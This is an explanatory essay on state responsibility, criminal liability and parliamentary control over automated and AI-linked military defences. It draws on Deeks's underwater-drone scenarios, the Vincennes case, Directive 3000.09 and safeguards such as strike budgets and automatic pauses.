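Iran sued the United States at the ICJ in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, but did not admit legal responsibility. The settlement ended the case before the judges ruled, and Papp (2016) notes that the court had still never decided the merits of any case about the use of force against an aircraft.

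It could be useful for a state to pay for the harm its machine caused by mistake without admitting fault. Leys suggests that a government might blame a technical failure to avoid further fighting, and discusses the law professor Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", under which a state would compensate victims without accepting moral blame. This would work best if the victim could check that the failure was real, because an aggressor could otherwise order a strike and blame its software.

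### A flawed system and a poisoned one

Deeks applies the standards to three imaginary cases involving armed underwater drones. Asterisks in the table mark verdicts she does not state explicitly, which are inferred from her reasoning and the general rules.

| Case | Strict liability | Honest and reasonable mistake | Abundance of caution | Does force majeure excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed system: A's drones sink two of B's warships | A is responsible | A may escape responsibility if it proves reasonable care | A is probably responsible | Probably not* |
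| Poisoned system: A's drones hit C's cruise ship and naval centre | A is responsible unless an excuse applies* | A is probably responsible if B poisoned the data before A's review; perhaps not if B interfered later | A is probably responsible, unless its security was very strong and the interference unforeseeable | Disputed, and only plausible if B interfered after the tests |
| Interacting systems: B's drones sink A's drones | B is responsible; A probably is not* | Both acted unreasonably | Both acted unreasonably, and this is easier to show | No longer |

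Force majeure can excuse a state that could not keep its obligations. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control must have made compliance materially impossible. A storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace is a standard example. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state assumed the risk of it.

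In the flawed-system case, two of B's warships sail peacefully through A's territorial sea, as international law allows. A's drones malfunction, mistake the passage for an imminent attack and sink both ships. Under the more lenient standard, A would have to prove that its training, testing and deployment were reasonable. That could be difficult if its engineers cannot discover why the drones fired. Deeks thinks thorough testing and attempts to trick the system should have exposed the fault. She would also expect A to switch off the drones and retest them. Even if A acted reasonably, it might still owe compensation, although lawyers dispute this.

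A could hardly plead force majeure, because it had built and chosen to deploy the system that malfunctioned. Leys foresees a different defence, that the machine acted outside its authority and so the state itself did not use force. This seems weak, because a state is responsible for soldiers who exceed their orders while acting as soldiers, and there is little reason to hold it less responsible for its own malfunctioning drones.

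In the case of the poisoned system, B corrupts A's software. A's drones then mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers for a warship from C, a neighbouring state, and fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory. A good review might have detected corrupted training data, so A has a better defence if B broke in after the review, provided that A's protection against hackers was reasonable. Deeks would also ask why the drones had no mechanism to disable themselves after a hack.

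Lawyers could disagree about whether force majeure applies here. A may say that it took every reasonable precaution and that B caused the attack. C may reply that anyone who deploys autonomous weapons should expect an opponent to tamper with them. A might also claim that B coerced it, but coercion normally means forcing a government to act against its will, and A's government did not know what was happening. Deeks considers the situation closer to a hijacking.

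B's own responsibility depends on what it could foresee. Few lawyers would call corrupting data a use of force in itself. If B could foresee that the drones would fire missiles, there is a stronger argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against C. Otherwise, it seems to have broken only the rule against intervening in A's affairs. B may also have violated IHL, since it took no steps to keep the sabotaged weapons from killing civilians.

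C has the most urgent decision, because it has just lost a ship full of civilians and may want to strike back. If C believes A's explanation, it should conclude that force is unnecessary. A would therefore have to contact C at once and might have to share forensic data from its drones. A navy would find that hard to do within an hour, particularly if the data would also reveal how its weapons work.

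### Two systems that escalate together

In the exchange between two fleets of underwater drones, State A's drones responded to jamming with warning shots, and State B's drones then sank A's drones. Deeks finds neither system inherently unlawful, but she doubts that gunfire was a reasonable response to jamming. B's response is easier to defend because its drones were in international waters, although no human life was at risk.

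Deeks considers whether force majeure could excuse both states, since neither intended or expected the exchange. She concludes that it might have in 2015, when such an encounter would have been extremely rare. States now use many more underwater drones, so she argues that a reasonable state would foresee unintended escalation between them, test its drones against opposing software, and set a higher threshold for reacting to other machines.

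A state that foresees some escalation can limit what its drones may do when they meet an unfamiliar machine, even if it cannot predict this particular sequence of sonar, jamming and missiles. The other conditions for force majeure also count against both states. Both could have complied with the law by keeping their drones at home or denying them permission to fire.

Governments made a similar point long before armed forces used AI. In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Twentieth Meeting* (1988), Zambia's delegate said of the Vincennes that electronic malfunction and human error were "foreseeable in air defence". Each published warning about interacting weapons makes it harder for a state to claim that it could not have foreseen such a mistake.

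A state cannot use a mistake as an excuse if the mistake was foreseeable, but it needs an excuse only if it has broken a rule. If warning shots are not a use of force, as American naval guidance holds, A may have been careless without violating the ban on force. Under strict liability, too, only B would be responsible, because it fired missiles in response to something short of an armed attack. Deeks's standard applies more directly to A's design choices, but she does not fully explain which rule those choices broke.

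### Linked components and shared networks

Deeks considers drone fleets that each belong to one state and are reviewed as a single weapon. She does not discuss defences assembled from separately approved parts or shared among allies. Conclusions about such defences are therefore inferences from her reasoning and the general law of state responsibility, and no court has tested those conclusions.

Suppose reviewers accept any component that is right at least 99 per cent of the time. Five components that each just meet this standard can fail it when linked in a chain. If their errors are independent and any one error makes the final result wrong, the chain is right only about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵).

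A change of purpose can do more damage than accumulated errors. Reviewers could properly approve software that labels tracks for the base's gun, which may fire on weak evidence, but their approval would mean little after someone connected the same labels to a missile battery. Article 36 covers new weapons and new means or methods of warfare, so officials who regard a data link as office equipment might not review it at all.

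A reasonable state should therefore review the whole chain, and repeat the review whenever a new connection lets a detection trigger a different weapon. If Deeks is right that states must anticipate clashes with an opponent's secret software, they have even less excuse for overlooking how their own components interact. These reviews would take a lot of work on a network that changes every week. A shorter review might be enough for connections that only display information to a person.

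When allies link their systems, one state's error can lead another to use force. Suppose one ally's radar reports an attack that never happened, and another ally's missile hits a neighbouring country in response. The state that fired the missile would be the obvious one to hold responsible, because it used force. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state that assists another's unlawful act is responsible only if it knew the circumstances. The state that owns the radar made an honest error, so it might avoid responsibility even though the error began on its territory.

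The firing state could argue that it reasonably trusted its ally. That argument would be more convincing if it had tested the ally's radar and could see the underlying data than if it had received only the word "hostile". Allies could agree in advance to share the compensation, but their agreement would not bind the victim.

In a shared network, one state's weapons may also fire in defence of another. The ICJ held in 1986 that a state may use force to defend another only if the victim declares that it has been attacked and asks for help. An automatic strike leaves no time for either. A treaty might serve as a standing request, but a general promise of mutual defence may not be specific enough. Allies may also disagree about when force against an imminent attack is lawful, so one member might consider itself entitled to fire on a warning when another would not.

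### Could AI help a state comply?

AI might also help governments avoid unlawful force. Deeks and colleagues suggest that governments could use machine learning to estimate how likely it is that another state's preparations, such as moving missile launchers, will lead to an attack. They cite a study that found that news coverage under authoritarian governments changed before armed conflict. Better warning could give a government time for diplomacy, and with a more accurate estimate it could conclude that no attack was coming.

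Software can also compare many more responses than a staff officer could in the same time. Roscini accepts that AI can estimate risks and predict the consequences of acting or doing nothing. If a program predicted that jamming a launcher would work as well as bombing it, bombing would be hard to justify as necessary.

He nevertheless doubts that programmers can turn necessity and proportionality into code, because both are abstract and depend heavily on context. He expects AI to create as many problems as it solves here. His objection, like Stroppa's similar one to autonomous cyber tools, is most convincing for systems that follow fixed rules. Language models are more flexible, but their answers in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues were unstable and could change when the options were reordered, which would be unacceptable in a legal adviser assessing necessity.

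AI could be more dependable as a record keeper. Leys expects objective standards to encourage states to store more of what their weapons detect, because states bear the burden of proof. A linked defence would need to save the original radar data, the software version, the system's confidence in each label and the names of those who approved each connection. A careful state could use these records to show that its mistake was reasonable, though a careless state would have good reason to keep them secret.

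## Commanders, engineers and legislatures: who can be held to account

A state's records of its linked defence also include the names of the engineer who connected two systems, the officer who switched the connection on and the minister who signed the approval. After an automatic counter-strike, each of them can truthfully say that they did not order an attack. Even if the state pays compensation for a mistaken strike, the victims' families and its own voters may want to know which of these people should lose their job or stand trial.

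### One strike and seven people

Suppose the army defending the base near the orchard has linked its radar to a missile battery. One night the radar reports twenty rockets that do not exist. Software labels the attack "confirmed", selects the ammunition depot sixty kilometres behind the orchard, and launches a missile twelve seconds after the first report. The missile kills eleven soldiers at the depot and eight civilians in the houses next to it.

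| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Radar's maker | How often the radar raises false alarms | Warned buyers not to let it trigger strikes |
| Missile's maker | That the missile hits whatever coordinate it receives | Built in a launch key that only a person can turn |
| Integrator | That a program applied the label "confirmed", using a threshold meant for a gun | Refused to make the connection, or reported the flaw |
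| Tester | That the chain responded well to recordings of real attacks | Added false radar tracks to the test |
| Commander | That the link was on; he thought an officer confirmed each attack | Limited the link to interception |
| Minister | A two-page summary about "automatic defence of the base" | Asked which weapons the link could fire |
| Operator on duty | What the screen showed for twelve seconds | Pressed a stop button, if there was one |

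The integrator understood the flaw but had no authority to cancel the project, and the minister who had that authority had read only two pages. Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* uses the established term "problem of many hands" for this difficulty, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can attribute it to any one of them. NATO has promised that humans will remain responsible for lethal decisions on its eastern border, but the promise does not specify which humans.

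The makers of these systems have growing influence, though they seem furthest from the strike. In March 2026 an American judge blocked the Pentagon from labelling the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) sees the dispute as a sign that private designers now help set the conditions under which militaries use force.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People usually hold a machine's maker or user responsible because one of them controls what it does. Matthias argued that this no longer works for a machine that learns from experience, because its maker and user can neither predict nor control what it does, and it would be unjust to blame them for it.

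Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and neither the programmer nor the officer controls its choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, and concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

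Critics reply that deploying a system nobody can predict is itself blameworthy. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is at fault even though they cannot know which child it will bite. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that commanders may not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the situation at hand, so any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, similarly rejects the argument that a developer should escape liability because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure.

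The critics have the better case on the depot strike. An engineer who had seen all the network's parts could have predicted the result, because the network could go wrong without learning anything. The army had divided the necessary knowledge among seven people and assigned nobody to combine it.

Their argument still leaves a smaller gap. A commander who carelessly accepts a risk is less guilty than one who orders an attack on civilians, so the blame may seem too small for nineteen deaths. Many human mistakes leave the same gap. The Pentagon, for example, cleared the captain and crew of the Vincennes. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds to the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who compares human and machine error in this way and expects autonomous weapons to be more accurate than people. If he is right about accuracy, victims might be better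 off with fewer mistakes, even if courts could punish nobody for those that remained.

### What a criminal court would have to prove

A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of it directly. Command responsibility applies to a commander who gave no such order but failed to control his forces. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must prove that:

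- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly;
- he knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it;
- he did not take the reasonable steps within his power to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation.

The depot strike may not involve a war crime. Most war crimes require intent, and the depot was a military target; nobody intended to hit the houses. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites Neil Davison's point that an autonomous weapon puts a non-human agent between a person's intention and the use of force. Software also doesn't fit the doctrine of command responsibility, which assumes subordinates who can commit crimes.

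Even if a court accepted that a crime had occurred, the knowledge requirement would be hard to meet. Suppose the commander had read that the link would fire by mistake about once in fifty years. He would have known of the risk, but not that a strike was coming that night. "Should have known" is a looser test and could cover a commander who ignored warnings. But it concerns crimes by his forces, and a warning about false alarms is not obviously a warning about crimes. A second mistaken strike would be much easier to prosecute, because the first would have shown him what the link could do.

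The minister would be even harder to convict. For civilian superiors, the Rome Statute requires proof that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The crime of aggression fits the minister's position better, since it applies to leaders who plan or start an unlawful use of force. However, it covers only manifest violations of the UN Charter, and a minister who honestly believed he was approving a defensive measure could deny the necessary intent.

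Some lawyers would solve this problem with strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, reject that approach. It would make convictions easier, but it could also imprison a commander who had tested the link thoroughly and followed every rule. Criminal law mostly does not reach the systems' makers. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* explores how existing criminal law might adapt to cover developers. But under the Rome Statute's rule on aiding a crime, the help must be given for the purpose of facilitating that crime, and a company that sells a radar for air defence has no such purpose.

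Civil claims face other obstacles. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States*. It held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the targets of authorised military action in wartime, even those chosen by mistake.

Road traffic law offers a different model. According to the think tank interface, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the car can do enough by itself. Interface proposes a similar scale for AI agents, with part of the responsibility moving to integrators at the middle levels of autonomy. An army could write such a scale into its contracts, though companies would probably charge more for accepting the risk.

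Military discipline is easier to apply than any of this. Filler points out that under US Navy regulations, a captain remains responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep, and the Navy may remove her from command without proving that she intended or expected it. An army could treat the commander of a linked defence the same way. Removal from command would be a mild penalty for nineteen deaths, but it would give the next commander a reason to ask what "confirmed" means.

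### Why the nearest operator gets the blame

In practice, investigators may look first at the operator who had twelve seconds. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems and found that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. In a 2019 article she called this role a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

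Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-over speed sensors caused the autopilot to hand control to a confused crew. The same pattern appeared in Arizona in 2018, when an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but she had not designed the software or disabled the emergency braking.

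Elish's evidence comes from a few detailed cases, so it cannot show how often this happens. The Navy's public account of the Gettysburg shootdown fits the pattern, since it listed human failings and left out the faulty identification equipment. Filler describes the other side of the pattern, in which senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge or control and responsibility moves down the ranks. Erskine and Miller add that leaders who imagine an AI system as almost human may hold the system responsible and excuse themselves.

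A human on the loop can serve to stop mistakes or to take the blame for them. Stopping mistakes requires time, information and a working stop button. A person who lacks these can still be blamed simply because they were listed as on duty.

### The people who make the connection

The integrator in the depot case had the best chance of noticing the danger, because it arose in the connection between components rather than in any one of them. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) distinguishes integrators, who fit an AI system into an existing organisation, from developers, who build it, and users, who act on its output. An integrator may be a project manager, a systems engineer or a lawyer. The article mainly concerns AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but its argument applies even more strongly to linked weapons.

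Developers seldom know much about military affairs, and generals and ministers seldom understand the technology, so integrators have to understand both. Policy documents still tend to overlook integrators. The summary of NATO's 2021 AI strategy repeatedly discusses developing and using AI, but mentions integration only when it covers making different systems work together.

Integrators also have less power than the people they serve. A minister or general can overrule them, or dismiss those who are outside consultants, and integrators who expect this may keep quiet about risks. Integrators also find it hard to test a system with its real users, because only a handful of leaders in a country decide on war, and those leaders change with each government.

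Müller and colleagues use a 2025 mistake by American officials to illustrate what can happen without integrators. The officials discussed a coming attack on Yemen in a group chat on the messaging app Signal. A journalist was in the group because one official's phone had stored the journalist's number under somebody else's name after an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether an ordinary phone with automatic contact updates was suitable for planning an attack.

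The article recommends that governments treat integrators' jobs as safety-critical, give them mandatory training and involve them before developers build anything. The first item on its ten-point list is whether the integration should happen at all. It also calls for minimum standards and rules of accountability, but does not work out who would be legally liable. If a government made integrators liable without letting them refuse a connection, it would shift the blame from operators to engineers for failures they had little power to prevent. It would be fairer to give integrators a right to refuse and to require any superior who overrules them to sign for the decision.

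### What a log leaves open

Suppose the depot network keeps a perfect log. It records the radar's report at 2:14:07, the label "confirmed" two seconds later with a confidence of 6 per cent, and the launch at 2:14:19. An investigator can see that the software used a threshold suitable for a gun but far too low for a strike. But she cannot determine from the log whether the integrator should have changed the threshold, the tester should have noticed it or the commander should have asked about it.

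Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct events, from accountability, which means that a particular person must answer for the consequences. Whether someone should answer depends on what their job required, which an army has to decide beforehand. Filler also notes that AI systems can leave better records than frightened people do. A good log can therefore help to convict or clear somebody once their duties are known.

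Machine logs also lack much of the evidence that investigators of past wars have used. In *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war*, Logan (2025) observes that governments create records of meetings when they consider war, and that AI does not produce such documents. As an alternative, she looks to the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which used new forms of evidence to hold people accountable when records were incomplete. For a linked defence, the most useful records may come from meetings held months before the strike, when officials approved the connections.

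Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", in which someone accepts responsibility for the decisions of a machine that cannot itself be held responsible. She would add an AI oversight body to the process for deciding whether to use force, and its members could accept this responsibility. This would settle in advance who has to answer. It would be fair only if the members could inspect the system and have it switched off, because otherwise the government would be appointing people to take the blame for decisions they could not control.

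### Starting a war before parliament knows

Voters can hold a minister to account through parliament, but if automated systems start a war, parliament may learn of it only afterwards. Deeks (2020) argues in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that autonomous cyber systems could bring a state close to war, or into one, before legislators or even other ministries can respond.

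She cites the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg on why legislators' involvement matters. They can demand evidence for a war, which helps to prevent bad ones, and a public vote can persuade an opponent to back down by showing that the country is serious. An automatic counter-attack gives legislators no chance to demand evidence or vote.

Countries give their parliaments very different powers over military action. The German parliament must approve non-defensive deployments abroad in advance. The French government must notify the National Assembly within three days of an intervention, and needs its approval only if the intervention continues beyond four months. The British government asked the House of Commons to approve military action in Syria in 2013 and lost the vote, but in 2018 carried out limited air strikes there without asking first.

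Apart from the problem of speed, legislators may not know that an automatic system exists, or may not understand it. Congress spent months trying to see the classified policy on how the US government approves offensive cyber operations. In 2013 the American intelligence chief disclosed that the NSA had unintentionally misdescribed a surveillance programme to a court, partly because its departments had no shared understanding of how the technology worked. Smaller parliaments have fewer resources. The Hungarian defence committee had a budget of €4,000 in 2004. In a Lawfare podcast about her later book, Deeks calls the combination of official secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box".

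Foreign and justice ministries could lose influence too. During the Obama administration, American agencies argued for weeks about whether to warn countries before sabotaging Islamic State's online services hosted on computers there. An automatic hack-back on the hospital's server would leave no time for that argument. But Deeks also sees an opportunity, because programmers have to write the rules in advance, and diplomats and civilian lawyers could help. The ministries could then argue once about servers in neutral countries, before anyone switches the system on.

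### American war powers

In *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, Ruhl (2026) writes that the framers of the US Constitution gave Congress the exclusive power to declare war and left the president the power to repel sudden attacks. Automatic interception fits easily within the president's power. An automatic strike on a depot is harder to describe as repelling an attack, and if the alarm was false, there was no attack to repel.

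The executive branch interprets its powers more broadly, holding that it needs prior approval from Congress only for a "war in a constitutional sense", which depends on the scale and circumstances of the deployment. As Deeks points out, cyber operations would almost never qualify, because they put few American troops at immediate risk, although they could lead to a conflict that does.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress and report to it when they send forces into hostilities, but it does not cover most cyber operations. A separate law requires the military to report certain sensitive cyber operations to the defence committees within 48 hours. Two systems exchanging one reply every two seconds would produce 86,400 replies in that time.

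Deeks has since described automatic self-defence as a possible delegation of the decision to start a war. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she compares this delegation to President Eisenhower's decision to let seven military officials launch nuclear weapons. In both cases, the authority may be used in a way the president did not intend, and the public may not know who made the decision. The comparison is limited because Eisenhower's officers, unlike an automated system, could judge whether an order made sense and later explain themselves.

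It is unclear whether Congress could forbid such a delegation. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) examines a bill that would have denied funds for using an autonomous system to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. A president could object that the Constitution lets the commander-in-chief choose his tactics and decide who carries out his orders, which might include choosing a machine. Supporters of the bill could answer that Congress decides which weapons the country has, and that the bill protects the president's authority by preventing a machine from exercising it. Deeks and Waxman think Congress would have a stronger legal case for refusing to fund the development of such a system than for restricting the use of an existing one.

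### What Congress could do

Deeks wants legislators to set rules before the military deploys autonomous cyber tools. A law could define when the military may use them, against which opponents and with what effects, and require limits on escalation. She would also send the 48-hour reports to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees, and have the reports cover sensitive operations against any country. Congress could also train its staff in machine learning and appoint independent experts with security clearances to review how the executive uses these tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, has since called for a law setting a minimum level of human involvement in the use of lethal force, and argues that Congress is moving much more slowly than the Pentagon.

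Some would reply that automation changes little, because executives already act first in emergencies. Even Germany lets its government respond to imminent danger before parliament votes. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* finds that neither Congress nor the courts have seriously challenged the American executive's permissive view of its own powers. Legislators can also approve force in advance. According to *Delegating War Powers* (2024), Congress authorised every major war that American presidents fought in the previous sixty years.

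The point about emergencies is weaker for automatic counter-attacks. A president who acts first has at least decided that there is an emergency, and Congress can question him about that decision afterwards. When software responds to a false alarm, there may have been no emergency, and the president may know no more about the decision than Congress does.

Advance approval is a better answer, and Deeks recommends it. In 2018 Congress passed a narrow version that allows the military to use cyber operations to disrupt sustained campaigns of cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. This law could cover an automatic counter-attack only if the system could identify one of those four countries as the attacker. Deeks warns that such a list could tempt another country to disguise its attack as coming from a listed one.

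A broad approval would give legislators little control. Congress authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001, and presidents later used the same law to justify fighting Islamic State. An approval for software can be more precise, because engineers have to specify what the software may do. A legislature could allow automatic interception indefinitely, allow automatic counter-fire for ninety days along a named stretch of border, and require a new human decision for anything further. It would have to vote before a crisis, since legislators find it very hard to oppose a fight once their country's forces have joined it.

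## Safeguards: limits in the machines and agreements between states

A law that permits automatic interception but forbids automatic strikes will not prevent those strikes unless engineers have built the same limit into the network. A state can adopt most such limits alone, because an exchange can fade if one side's response factor is low enough. Other measures, such as agreed signals between warships, work only if both states take part.

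### Limits a state can build by itself

The strictest limit is to keep the interception and strike systems unconnected. The radar at the base near the orchard can still direct the guns, but a person must enter the coordinate at the missile battery and turn a key. A false track could then cause the guns to waste ammunition or hit a friendly aircraft, but it could not by itself trigger a strike that destroys the depot. The manual step delays a strike by a few minutes, which matters only for targets that can move.

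This limit fails if someone later makes the connection, most likely in a crisis. A physical lock is harder to bypass than a software setting. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with code locks called permissive action links, which prevent a crew from arming a weapon without a code from higher command. A missile battery could have a similar lock for ground targets, but it then could not strike them if it lost contact with headquarters.

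Engineers can also limit where a system may strike. The software could accept coordinates in the orchard and refuse any further back. An opponent who learns where the boundary is can park launchers beyond it. The boundary also needs a margin, because missiles don't always land where they are aimed. If impacts scatter around the intended point with a typical error of 50 metres in each direction, about one in 740 missiles aimed 150 metres inside the boundary will still land outside it. False satellite navigation signals could cause much larger errors.

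A limit on targets might allow automatic fire only at objects with nobody aboard. Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams responded mildly to the loss of a drone, so such a limit should make human retaliation less likely. But the software has to recognise whether anyone is aboard, and the Patriot system wrongly classified a Tornado carrying two airmen as a missile.

Limiting the force of each response still allows a large total when responses are frequent. A system that may use up to 10 units of force every two seconds can use 300 units in a minute. A limit on total force for the whole incident is safer. For example, the launchers would lock after 50 units until a person released more, and the opponent's software would soon have no new strikes to respond to.

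The batteries have to share this budget of 50 units, because ten batteries with 50 units each could fire 500. A central counter enforces the shared limit while the radios work. If the radios might fail, headquarters can give each battery 5 units in advance, which keeps the total at 50 but could leave the battery under the heaviest attack with too little. The budget should exclude interceptors, since a defender may need all of them.

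Alarms can alert a person to step in before an automated response escalates, as Deeks and colleagues recommended for cyber defence. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. ARI argues that an operator with less time can only approve what the machine proposes.

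An officer can approve a strike in five seconds, but can seldom discover in that time that a radar is wrong. For a fixed target such as the depot, a law could require ten minutes for review with little military disadvantage. The system should also hold its strike if nobody answers the alarm. Review by an officer fails as a safeguard if there are too many alarms. A system that alerts an officer whenever the chance of an attack reaches 2 per cent could be wrong 49 times out of 50, and the officer will learn to dismiss its alarms.

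Independent confirmation greatly reduces false triggers, as it did under the two-sensor rule, provided the sensors do not share a fault. For a strike on the ground, the best confirmation is often the impact of the first rockets, because a false radar track produces no impact. But the defender must then wait out the first salvo, which could destroy the weapons it would use to respond. Concrete shelters and spare launchers reduce this risk, so they are also a safeguard against false alarms. Confirmation does not help when a third state fires real rockets.

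Finally, a state can test its system against the opponent's likely software, as Deeks's "abundance of caution" standard would require. If a navy simulates *N* encounters, each with a chance *p* of escalating, the chance that none escalates is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3/*N*. After 3,000 runs without escalation, the navy can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 would escalate.

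That figure holds only for opponents like the simulated ones, and a real opponent can change its software overnight. ARI also wants the Pentagon to refuse to buy an AI system until its maker has documented its training data, known failures and suitable uses. An integrator could then see from this documentation that a program intended for a gun was unsuitable for a missile battery.

### Automatic pauses and stock market circuit breakers

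A stock market circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. These two halts can be triggered only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

A separate rule for individual shares blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Regulators introduced this rule after the flash crash of 2010, when the market-wide breaker never tripped because it required a larger fall.

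These trading halts work because every order passes through an exchange's computer, which can reject all orders at once, so no trader can sell during the pause while the others wait. Everyone also accepts a single number, the price, as the trigger.

A circuit breaker can still make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced one for its stock market that halted trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator then suspended it and acknowledged that traders had rushed to sell before the market shut. A commander who expected a pause might have a similar reason to fire before it began.

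Opposing armies have no shared computer system that can block both sides' missile launches, and if only one side pauses, the other can use the time to advance. They also have no agreed measure of how intense a battle has become, and a halt would not stop most missiles already in flight.

Each state controls its own side of an exchange of automatic strikes. It could halt its automatic strikes for an hour after, say, the third one in ten minutes, while continuing to intercept incoming attacks. If the exchange began by mistake, the opponent's software would then have no further strikes to answer. A commander could still order a strike during the pause if the attack was deliberate. This safeguard has few drawbacks, except for a state that fears losing its missiles within that hour. An alliance could apply the same pause to its whole network if its members agreed in advance who could lift it.

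### Directive 3000.09 and other national rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a human in the loop. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

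According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators and commanders must be trained in what the system can and cannot do, and its controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators". These requirements matter because operators can fire by mistake, as happened when the Patriot officer ordered "ready" and unintentionally fired at an American jet.

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). One exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, as long as the weapons fire at objects rather than people. Patriot and Phalanx fit this description in their usual roles. A similar exemption covers supervised defences for uncrewed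 vessels and vehicles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in urgent cases.

The directive excludes cyber systems, unarmed uncrewed platforms and mines, among other things, according to a clause reproduced by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. Excluding a surveillance drone is reasonable if it only sends pictures to an analyst, but a detection by the same drone could trigger a missile.

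The exemptions therefore suit interception but make it easy to miss links between systems. If a radar could trigger a missile strike on the depot without a person's decision, the combination should count as an autonomous weapon and need a senior review. The directive also calls for a new review when an approved weapon's targets or software change substantially, but either review depends on an official first noticing the link.

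It is hard to tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Every weapon may have qualified for an exemption, or the reviews may have been secret.

The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), orders a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon had until early September to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public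 version. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about a change within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary in June that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For linked defences, the most important question is whether the definition covers a network or only the weapon at its end.

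Many governments publish much less. Britain said in 2022 that it opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", which is almost as vague as NATO's promise of human responsibility.

### An agreement on incidents between machines

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years in which their ships and aircraft had harassed one another and sometimes collided. It forbids ships to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's passing ships. It also requires ships to avoid collisions and use recognised signals, and requires the two navies to meet every year to discuss incidents. It does not limit the number of ships or weapons either side may have, which made it much easier to accept than a disarmament treaty.

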